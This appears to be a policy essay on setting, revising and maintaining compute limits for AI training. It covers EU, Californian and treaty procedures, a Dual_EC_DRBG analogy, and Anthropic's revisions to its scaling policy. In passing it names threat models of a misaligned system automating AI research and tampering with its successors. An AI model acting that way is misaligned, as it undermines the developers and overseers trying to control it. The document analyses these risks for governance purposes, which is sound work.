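If a limit falls from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a model like gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is now above it. Whether people can safely keep using such a model depends on why the limit fell. If it fell because of a better way to pre-train models, the old model is no more dangerous than before, and only new runs above the new limit need to stop. If it fell because of a new post-training method, developers could continue to offer the model but not improve it. If it fell because tests showed that models of that size were already dangerous, the company hosting the model would have to restrict or withdraw it.

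The maintainer can also ask hosting sites to stop distributing the model, but none of these choices affects copies that people have already downloaded. NIST has an easier task when it retires an algorithm such as SHA-1, because users who stop relying on it are protected even if attackers keep using it.

Allowing old models to stay in use also favours the companies that own them. These companies could keep selling models that newcomers could no longer build, even if the counting rule stopped them from distilling those models into new ones.

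Developers may also rush to finish large models before a lower limit takes effect. With 5,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 58 days, so three months' notice leaves time to complete one more. The maintainer also has to decide how to treat unfinished runs. Epoch AI's projection assumes that the largest runs last at least 100 days. A limit that falls steadily by a factor of three each year drops by 26% over 100 days, so a run planned exactly at the limit would exceed it by the end. It is safer to apply the limit in force when the run finishes, and developers can plan for that if they know the formula.

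### The cost of unpredictable changes

Developers plan their computing centres years ahead. Epoch AI says it takes about two years to build a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power. It estimates that one such site, the Anthropic–Amazon centre at New Carlisle, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the centre could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in ten hours, or one of 10²⁷ in six weeks. If the limit were suddenly cut from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵, the owner could still run finished models and train many small ones, but it might not have built the centre on that scale had it expected the cut.

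According to Bertuzzi, the EU's difficulty is reconciling adaptability with legal predictability. Publishing a formula makes revisions easier to predict, but honest guidance may still cover a wide range. If the limit is now 10²⁵ FLOP and the maintainer expects efficiency to grow between threefold and tenfold a year, it could promise only that the limit in two years would be between 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It could publish that range and explain which measurements would move the limit towards either end.

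Developers who fear a sudden cut also have a reason to hide results that might cause one. The maintainer could reduce this incentive by lowering the limit for everyone at the same time, so that the company reporting a dangerous result doesn't fall behind its competitors. It could also give that company more time to wind down commercial services that don't add to the danger, but not to finish a dangerous training run, because that would defeat the purpose of the cut.

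## Who maintains the guidance and how a revision is adopted

Someone has to decide that the evidence justifies a new number, and someone with legal authority has to adopt it. In the EU, a new threshold normally takes effect at least three months after the European Commission adopts it. In California the process would usually take about a year, while under the MIRI draft treaty a single official could change a limit in a day. The procedures also differ in what happens when the people in charge can't agree.

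### Seven possible maintainers

The table gives rough judgements about typical bodies of each kind.

| Maintainer | Expertise | Access to confidential data | Independence | Speed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Relies on advisers | Can summon witnesses, but works mostly in public | Answers to voters; lobbyists can reach it | Months to years | Makes law |
| Executive agency | Can hire specialists | Good, if the law lets it demand records | Follows the government's priorities | Weeks to months | Whatever the law delegates |
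| Standards body | Strong, much of it from industry | Little | Members' employers have a stake | Years | Voluntary, unless a law refers to its standards |
| Government AI institute | Strong in testing models | Often depends on agreements with developers | Needs money from ministers and access from developers | Weeks | Usually advisory |
| Industry association | Strong | Members can share what they choose | Weak | Weeks, if members agree | Over its members only |
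| Academic group | Strong, but often outside the largest projects | Almost none | Strong, unless developers fund it | Weeks | None |
| Treaty organisation | Can recruit from member states | Good, if the treaty allows inspections | Depends on its most powerful members | Days to years | Binds member states |

Academics such as Lenstra and Verheul could publish good recommendations for key lengths because the evidence they used, chip prices and published attacks, was public. A compute limit depends on test results and training records that developers mostly keep private, so its maintainer needs a legal right to see them. The European Commission has had such a right since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release and restrict access to them.

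Standards bodies have the expertise but can be very slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard came out that month, 41 months after the request. If training efficiency triples each year, it increases about 43-fold in 41 months. By then, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

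An industry association such as the Frontier Model Forum could supply evidence, but its members are the companies the limit would bind. An executive agency can act faster than a legislature, though its work may not outlast a change of government, as happened with the revoked US order.

None of the seven does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. A technical body with access to confidential records could calculate the number, and a public authority could then have a fixed period to adopt it or explain in writing why it won't. The United States divides the work on cryptography similarly, with NIST writing the guidance and the White House telling agencies when to follow it.

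### How the EU amends its threshold

The Commission doesn't need a new law to change the EU's threshold. Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 51* says that it "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts under powers that the legislature has given it. Article 97, which the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* reproduces, sets out the steps:

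1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both say that they won't object.

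Parliament and the Council can block the new number but can't substitute their own. Under the EU treaties, an objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power, although any act already in force would remain valid. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution opposes the renewal.

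The objection period is long compared with how quickly training compute grows. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so the largest runs grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 in three months and 2 to 2.2 in six. They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. If Parliament or the Council used the full six months, each new threshold would take effect just as the next review was due.

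This delay is tolerable for a reporting threshold because the Commission can still impose the same duties on a particular model below the threshold. A safety limit would have no such remedy once someone had built the model.

### Who advises the Commission

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, continuously monitors technical developments, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provides research. It assembled 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 and published their work as six studies in October 2025 (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

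Erben and colleagues tentatively favoured having a permanent body update the threshold, because its staff would build up expertise that a committee that met only occasionally couldn't. They conceded that developers would find its decisions harder to predict, and that companies might time their disclosures to influence them. The editors warned that the study's recommendations did not represent the Commission's position.

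The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The 2025 call for applications, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, listed compute measurement among the skills sought. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members serve renewable two-year terms, publicly declare their interests, and may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers or take instructions from anyone.

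The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it considers dangerous. The Commission can then investigate the model or classify it as a systemic risk. The panel can also ask for a developer's documents if a third of its members agree, but the AI Office may refuse. The panel cannot change the threshold or make the Commission change it.

### Why the EU threshold had not changed

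In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission intended to use a meeting on 18 September to tell member states about its plan to update the threshold.

Seven months later, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a LexisNexis summary of an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

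The public record suggests several reasons for the delay. The words "when necessary" set no deadline. France and Germany wanted a revision to give their companies relief, while Erben and colleagues wanted one to concentrate scarce regulatory staff on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission would have had to decide what the number was for before changing it. The scientific panel could not yet help, because the Commission appointed its members only on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed.

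The EU amended the AI Act that summer. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). The final law, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect 250 days later, on 27 July 2026. It postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems and banned some uses of AI to make intimate images. The threshold stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP, as the Commission had preferred to keep that question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

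The legislature rewrote large parts of the Act in less time than the Commission spent considering one number. If the Commission adopted an amendment in December 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027, or in June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

### California's annual review

California's SB 53 gives the technical review to the state's Department of Technology and leaves the decision to the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether the legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

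SB 53 requires the department to consult academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. The department must also consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify this. If a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department should follow that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

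The department can't change the threshold itself. A legislator would have to introduce a bill, both houses would have to pass it and the governor would have to sign it. Ordinary California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change recommended in January 2027 would probably take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds majority in each house.

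*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation. The governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 gives elected legislators the final say, which is reasonable for a threshold that decides who has to file reports. A year's wait would be much more dangerous for a safety limit. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, a tenfold margin would be gone by the time the new law took effect.

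### Emergency changes in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and may admit other powerful states. Every member can veto a change to the compute limits. They want few members so that the council can respond quickly. If each member independently approves 90% of proposed changes, a council of two will adopt 81% of them, but a council of ten will adopt only about 35%.

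The draft also lets the director-general, the organisation's senior official, change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Suppose researchers discover a training method seven times as efficient as existing ones, the gain that Scher and colleagues attribute to the transformer. The director-general could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP that day, which would keep the strongest legal model about as capable as before. If the United States and China both approved within 30 days, the cut would become permanent. By then, the EU would probably still be waiting for objections, and California might not have introduced a bill.

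Suppose China suspects that the discovery is an American pretext for slowing down Chinese companies, and vetoes the cut. On day 31 the limit returns to 10²⁴ FLOP, so the emergency power has delayed runs of that size by a month. With the new method, such a run could legally produce a model that would previously have taken 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 took.

After losing the vote on the limit, the United States could still prevent the run by having its inspectors refuse permission. This depends on the inspectors recognising the new method in the training code.

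An EU delegated act enters into force if Parliament and the Council do nothing, whereas an emergency cut under the MIRI draft ends if the draft's own council does nothing. A safer rule would keep an emergency cut in force until that council voted to end it, and would require advance approval for any increase. A deadlock would then leave the lower limit in place.

But one official could then restrict two superpowers indefinitely, and neither would be likely to sign such a treaty. As a compromise, the reduction could continue after 30 days if at least one council member supported it. A country that was behind in AI might abuse this to hold back its rival, but it would have to accept the same limit itself. The treaty would also have to say whether the director-general could reissue the order after it lapsed, since repeated orders could bypass the council.

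### What happened with Dual_EC_DRBG

Even a fast procedure with clear legal authority can produce bad guidance if the maintainer relies on an adviser with other interests. NIST learned this from Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to create cryptographic keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can reconstruct the keys.

In 2006, NIST included four random number generators in a standard. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also intercepts foreign ones. Dual_EC_DRBG relied on two constants, points P and Q on an elliptic curve, and the standard did not show how the NSA had chosen them.

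In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, explained why this mattered. Someone who chose the points could secretly know a number d for which:

P = dQ

Someone who knew d could use about 32 bytes of output to work out the generator's internal state and predict all its later output. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that the NSA had kept d. Outsiders couldn't check, because elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the assumption that nobody can solve problems like finding d from P and Q.

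NIST kept the generator in its standard for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden pointed to a deliberate weakness. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it dropped the generator from a draft revision of the standard.

A hidden weakness can also help people other than its creator. The network equipment company Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in some firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2015, Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered the software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q, which would have let anyone who knew the matching secret decrypt traffic.

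An outside committee reviewed NIST's work in 2014 and advised it to hire more cryptographers, so that the agency could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. US law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. In 2016 NIST published new rules for developing cryptographic standards, in which it committed to being more open about public comments and the NSA's contributions.

That year it also invited researchers around the world to propose post-quantum algorithms and attack each other's designs. One candidate, SIKE, survived several rounds until 2022, when two researchers broke a version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. The open process exposed the weakness before NIST had standardised SIKE.

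A compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP with no derivation has the same defect as an unexplained cryptographic constant Q, because outsiders can't tell whether the maintainer chose it for safety or for another reason. A security agency, for example, might favour a limit just above its own country's largest project. Cryptographers often avoid suspicion by taking constants from a public source, such as the digits of pi. The maintainer of a compute limit could publish its formula and counting rule before collecting the estimates that go into them, which would make it harder to adjust the method to reach a desired number.

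The six-year delay suggests that when an outsider publishes a specific technical objection, the maintainer should also have to answer it within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days.

### What each edition should contain

The table shows an example of what a maintainer could publish with each edition of a safety limit. Its ranges come from the earlier calculation, in which a limit of 10²³ FLOP had a 10% chance of being too high. The other entries are invented.

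| Part | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The limit, what it covers and how to count | 10²³ FLOP of cumulative training compute, counted by the EU's rules |
| Threat model | The harm, the actor and the actor's resources | A misaligned system that can automate AI research, with all its developer's chips |
| Evidence | A range and a source for each input, and the full calculation | Danger begins between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP; efficiency grows 2- to 50-fold a year; later improvements are worth a factor of 5 to 20 |
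| Dissent | Who disagrees, about which input, and what limit follows | One of nine members expects 60-fold growth instead of a middle value of 10, and recommends 7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Change log | The old number, the reason for the change and the effect on existing models | Lowered from 3 × 10²³ FLOP because of a new post-training method; developers may offer existing models but not train them further |
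| Expiry date | The last day of validity and what happens afterwards | 30 June 2028; the limit then falls to 3 × 10²² FLOP unless the maintainer renews it |

The change log should also record changes to the counting rule, because a maintainer that stopped counting reinforcement learning compute would loosen the limit without changing the number.

Dissent is most useful when it is stated as a number. Erben and colleagues note in their study that being an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim. This is honest, but readers can't tell whether one of the four disagreed with raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. In the example, the dissenting member's estimate of efficiency is six times the middle value, which lowers the limit by a factor of 6¹·⁵, or about 15, over 18 months. Readers can see exactly where the members disagree and check a year later whose estimate was closer.

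Each edition should also name the people who approved it and declare their interests, as the EU's scientific panel does for its members. A non-binding forecast of future thresholds, which Erben and colleagues suggest, could appear beside the expiry date.

### Evidence that could help misusers

Some of this evidence could help the people the limit is meant to stop. An attacker who read that a model had guided novices through a particular laboratory procedure would know which model to download and which procedure to try. A description of a more efficient training method, or of the clusters that inspectors tend to miss, would help anyone trying to build a forbidden model in secret.

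Cryptographers face a milder version of this problem, because users can replace a broken algorithm, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model.

The maintainer could put the dangerous details in a confidential annex and publish everything else. The public edition would give the range for each input, the calculation and a general description of the tests. The annex would contain the test questions, the successful methods and the names of any models still available for download. Two teams with access to the annex could each calculate a limit independently, and the maintainer could publish both results. If the results differed widely, readers would know that the evidence was weak.

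Secrecy also makes it easier to hide mistakes or favours. The maintainer could publish a hash of the annex, then release the annex itself once the details are no longer dangerous, so that anyone could check that it hadn't been altered. A hash can't show that the original evidence was any good, so independent reviewers would still have to read that evidence.

Changing the limit can also reveal a discovery. If a maintainer suddenly divides the limit by seven, competitors will guess that someone has found a sevenfold improvement and start looking for it. In a scheduled review, the maintainer could hide the exact gain by rounding the new limit down to the nearest power of ten. An emergency cut would still reveal that someone had made a discovery, but leaving the limit unchanged would let people who already knew the method use it legally.

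## When the developer builds the system the limit guards against

A developer bound by a compute limit chooses how capable its next model will be, whereas cryptographers who recommend a key length don't control how strong attackers become. The developer also earns more if the model is stronger, runs most of the tests that could show the model is dangerous, and knows about training methods and unreleased models that the maintainer may never hear of.

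The commercial pressure is strong. Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. Investors who pay that much expect better models. Barnett argues that the people who end up leading AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from building it. They could therefore misjudge a risk without intending to deceive anyone.

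### Efficiency that outsiders can't see

Suppose a maintainer estimates that the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP with published training methods, and sets a limit of 10²⁵ to leave a tenfold margin. One developer has private methods that are ten times as efficient as the public baseline. It can obey the limit and still reach the danger point:

10²⁵ FLOP × 10 = 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute

The developer has broken no rule and reported its compute accurately. Inspectors who counted every chip would find nothing wrong.

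If published methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold lead equals about two years of public progress. Outsiders don't know whether any company is that far ahead, but the companies have a fairly good idea of their own position. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) tracked effective compute through measures such as the model's loss on test data. The companies may therefore already have the most important number the maintainer is missing.

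A compute limit gives developers a new reason to keep secret how much their training methods have improved. Without a limit, a company can build a stronger model by buying more chips or by finding better methods. At the limit, it can't use more chips for training, so better methods become more valuable. If it honestly reports a large gain from them, the maintainer may lower the limit.

Lowering the limit for everyone is a clumsy solution because no single number suits both the leader and companies that use only published methods. A maintainer that assumed a tenfold lead across the industry would have to publish a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. This would bring the leader back to 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, as intended, but the other companies would have to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the danger point.

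### When models do the research

A discovery made inside one company may not stay there long. Researchers change jobs, rivals find the same method, and spies steal code. The safe limit then falls for every developer, and it falls faster if AI models speed up the research.

Forethought's rough research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes that developers stop at a level of AI capability it considers very dangerous, when AI could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means getting more capability from the same hardware, for example through better algorithms, data or fine-tuning. If the compute needed for a given capability had been halving every 12 months, it would halve every four months at the faster rate, an eightfold fall in a year. A tenfold safety margin would last 13 months instead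 of 40.

Forethought wants developers to pause earlier, when progress has doubled in speed. Developers would measure their speed every two months. The warning would be three years' worth of progress in 18 months if AI was plausibly the cause, or one year's worth in six months if AI was very likely the cause. Because progress might jump straight past the doubling, developers would separately test whether a model can do AI research tasks on its own. A model that failed at least 60% of the tasks, for instance, might be unlikely to speed up research much.

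After either warning, a developer could continue only with strong protections, including security against state attackers, safeguards against a misaligned model tampering with its successors, and approval from a responsible outside organisation. Forethought also points out that companies can now roughly observe how many chips a rival has, which lets them rule out extremely rapid progress by that rival. If software alone could drive such progress, companies would lose that reassurance and might rush.

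Companies' published figures show how much AI contributes to their work, but not how much faster progress has become. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The team needs 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it works only about 1.6 times as fast. The gain in capabilities could be smaller still, because experiments also need chips and good ideas.

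In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, which at the time meant fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

The threshold has since changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also consider it crossed if AI capabilities were advancing at least twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research, and this seemed likely to speed progress further. In Anthropic's example, training compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice that rate would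 be 81-fold growth a year (9 × 9).

This alarm goes off later than Forethought's. If training compute kept growing threefold a year, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold a year for their combined growth to reach 81-fold. Since 27 = 3³, software progress would be three times as fast as before. Forethought considers that speed very dangerous and recommends a pause at an earlier point.

A compute limit would delay the alarm further. Once the largest runs reached the limit, training compute would stop growing, and the whole 81-fold increase would have to come from efficiency. If efficiency grew only ninefold a year, capabilities would advance no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count this as a dramatic acceleration. But efficiency would be improving at twice its old rate, and a tenfold safety margin would last about one year instead of two. A maintainer therefore needs to track efficiency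 separately from overall progress.

### Choosing the tests and the threat model

Developers also decide which attackers their safeguards have to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards called ASL-3, aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also amended the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed its own obligations in the same month it first applied them.

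The developer can also change the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed often. A maintainer would face the same problem. But a developer that can change the test after seeing the model can more easily reach the conclusion it wants, even unconsciously.

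When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. These omissions could make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. Outsiders know about the lapses because the company disclosed them, and they have no easy way to find any that it missed.

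More honest testing would still leave some doubt. Claude models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results aren't enough to show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Because the evidence permits either conclusion, it matters a great deal who chooses between them.

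### How Anthropic revised its margin

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was close to a private compute limit with a stated margin. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and other tools. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began.

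Suppose the danger begins at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning from 10²⁶. A model just below 10²⁶ passes. The next test comes at almost 4 × 10²⁶, past the warning level but a third below the danger level. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 while staff complete the tests. Anthropic promised to pause training if they found a warning sign and the right safeguards weren't ready, and to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

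| Policy in force from | When Anthropic reviews the danger | Stated margin | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold | Pause training |
| October 2024 | Every fourfold rise, or after six months of post-training improvements | No fixed factor | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
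| February 2026, as amended to July | Risk report every three to six months, with extra reports on some models | None | Firm promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

The sixfold margin lasted 13 months. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. In the 2024 policy it explained that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise factor. It also lengthened the three-month interval because staff had been rushing tests instead of improving them. These are fair technical reasons, and a public maintainer could face the same difficulties. But Anthropic dropped the number, even though greater uncertainty is normally a reason for a larger margin.

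The promise to pause became more flexible in stages. By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. The company gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited RAND's finding that nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable states.

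If a model crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic now promises to delay it in two situations. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it will wait until its protections are as good as theirs.

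Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a limit may matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to it. In 2023, by contrast, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make a similar risk from its own models acceptable. Even then, it allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

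The new schedule no longer depends on effective compute. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the largest training runs grow fivefold, effective compute rises about sevenfold in six months, more than the old sixfold margin. To cover large jumps between reports, Anthropic also analyses any significantly more capable model at release. For an internal model, it does so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

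Under the first policy, if a model had already passed into the next level of danger during training, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights, consider deleting them, and revise the policy to prevent a repeat. A pause at that stage may contain the damage, but it can't replace a margin, because the dangerous model already exists. The company would also be deciding when to resume while losing money from the delay.

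### The case for and against developer-led limits

Developers can set limits on capability directly, and these work even when a company doesn't disclose how efficient its methods are. A company with methods ten times as efficient reaches a capability threshold with a tenth of the compute, but the threshold still applies. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds more than any other kind of threshold. Developers can also test a model during training, long before outsiders could normally see it.

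Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the EU's compute threshold stayed the same. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

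But a company can loosen its own rules as quickly as it tightens them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company. No one outside the company has to agree. Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research in February, reworded it in April and revised it again in July. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications and admitted in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". There is no evidence that it moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has clarified a rule for that reason.

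Anthropic itself makes the strongest argument against relying on developers. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. In June 2026, it also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

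It is probably best to let developers' own tests justify stopping below a public limit, but not exceeding it. The maintainer would still benefit from what developers know, and a company's mistake in its own favour would do less harm.

### Disclosing efficiency gains in confidence

Developers could report their efficiency to the maintainer confidentially, and the maintainer could then adjust the limit for each of them. A developer ten times as efficient as the public baseline would have its limit cut from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. It would still benefit from its discovery, because training the same model would cost $700,000 instead of $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price. But it couldn't use the saving to build a more capable model than the limit was meant to allow.

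To catch a developer that understates its efficiency, the maintainer could have the developer's staff train several small models with the old and new methods while the maintainer's experts watch. Some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so the maintainer would also have to add a margin for error or check again after the first large run.

Companies will also worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The maintainer could also keep the individual limits secret, since competitors could infer the exact size of the gain from a limit of 10²⁴. Secret limits are harder for the public to check, so an independent reviewer would need to see them.

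### Inspectors, auditors and employees

Someone who works inside a company can notice changes between formal reports. Among other options, Barnett suggests resident inspectors, modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For a compute limit, they could watch how a company divides its chips between training and other work, and how much research its models do before release. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for problems. Inspectors could use the same records if they could also check that nothing was missing.

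Inspectors who spend years at one company may start to share its views. The maintainer could rotate them between companies and pay them itself. It would also have to give them the power to stop a run, or at least to alert someone who can, because an inspector who can only watch might document a violation that nobody prevents.

Outside auditors would visit less often but could examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A limit that depends on truthful reports of private efficiency needs something close to the highest level. Until auditors can provide that, the safety margin has to allow for the possibility that a developer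 is misleading them.

Auditors also need independence from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the auditing and AI industries. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

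Anthropic's current rules meet some of these standards. Outside reviewers of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They may publish their disagreements but can't block a decision. However, a full review is required only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and omits important information from the public version. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

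Employees may notice a problem that inspectors and auditors miss. Anthropic shows its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance could see these reports, but the company narrowed access because some of the information was highly sensitive and its workforce was growing. Anthropic also accepts anonymous complaints and promises to protect complainants from retaliation. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

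Reports made through these internal channels go to managers and the board. Barnett wants governments to protect whistleblowers. For a compute limit, that protection would have to cover confidential reports to the maintainer about hidden training runs or understated efficiency. But Forethought warns that if AI progress becomes very fast, employees may not have time to speak up before the company has built the next system.

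### A stricter limit when evidence is missing

A maintainer can't make a company reveal every secret, but it could discourage secrecy by setting a low default limit and raising it only for developers that provide evidence of how efficient their methods are. Suppose the default limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the assumption that a developer is ten times as efficient as the public baseline. A developer that shows its methods are only twice as efficient can have its limit raised to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

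The default fails if it is based on too small an efficiency lead. A developer whose methods are 30 times as efficient as published ones would get a limit of only 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP if it told the truth. By staying silent, it could use 10²⁴ FLOP, which is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ with published methods and three times what the maintainer intended. The default therefore has to reflect the largest lead that anyone could plausibly have. As developers with smaller leads come forward, continued silence becomes a sign of a large lead, and the maintainer can lower the default again.

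The maintainer could treat missing test results the same way. If a developer refuses to show how well its models automate research, the maintainer can assume the fastest rate of progress in its range when it calculates that developer's limit. Developers could still keep sensitive material from the public. Anthropic, for example, allows itself to leave technical details of its models and training methods out of its public risk reports, and it could keep doing so without penalty if it showed those details to the maintainer.

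Small companies and universities would need a simple way to avoid the default, since they can't afford audits and usually rely on published methods. They could submit their training code and a list of the methods they used, and the maintainer could check a random sample. A small team that made a breakthrough would then have to report it or risk a penalty, just as a large company would.
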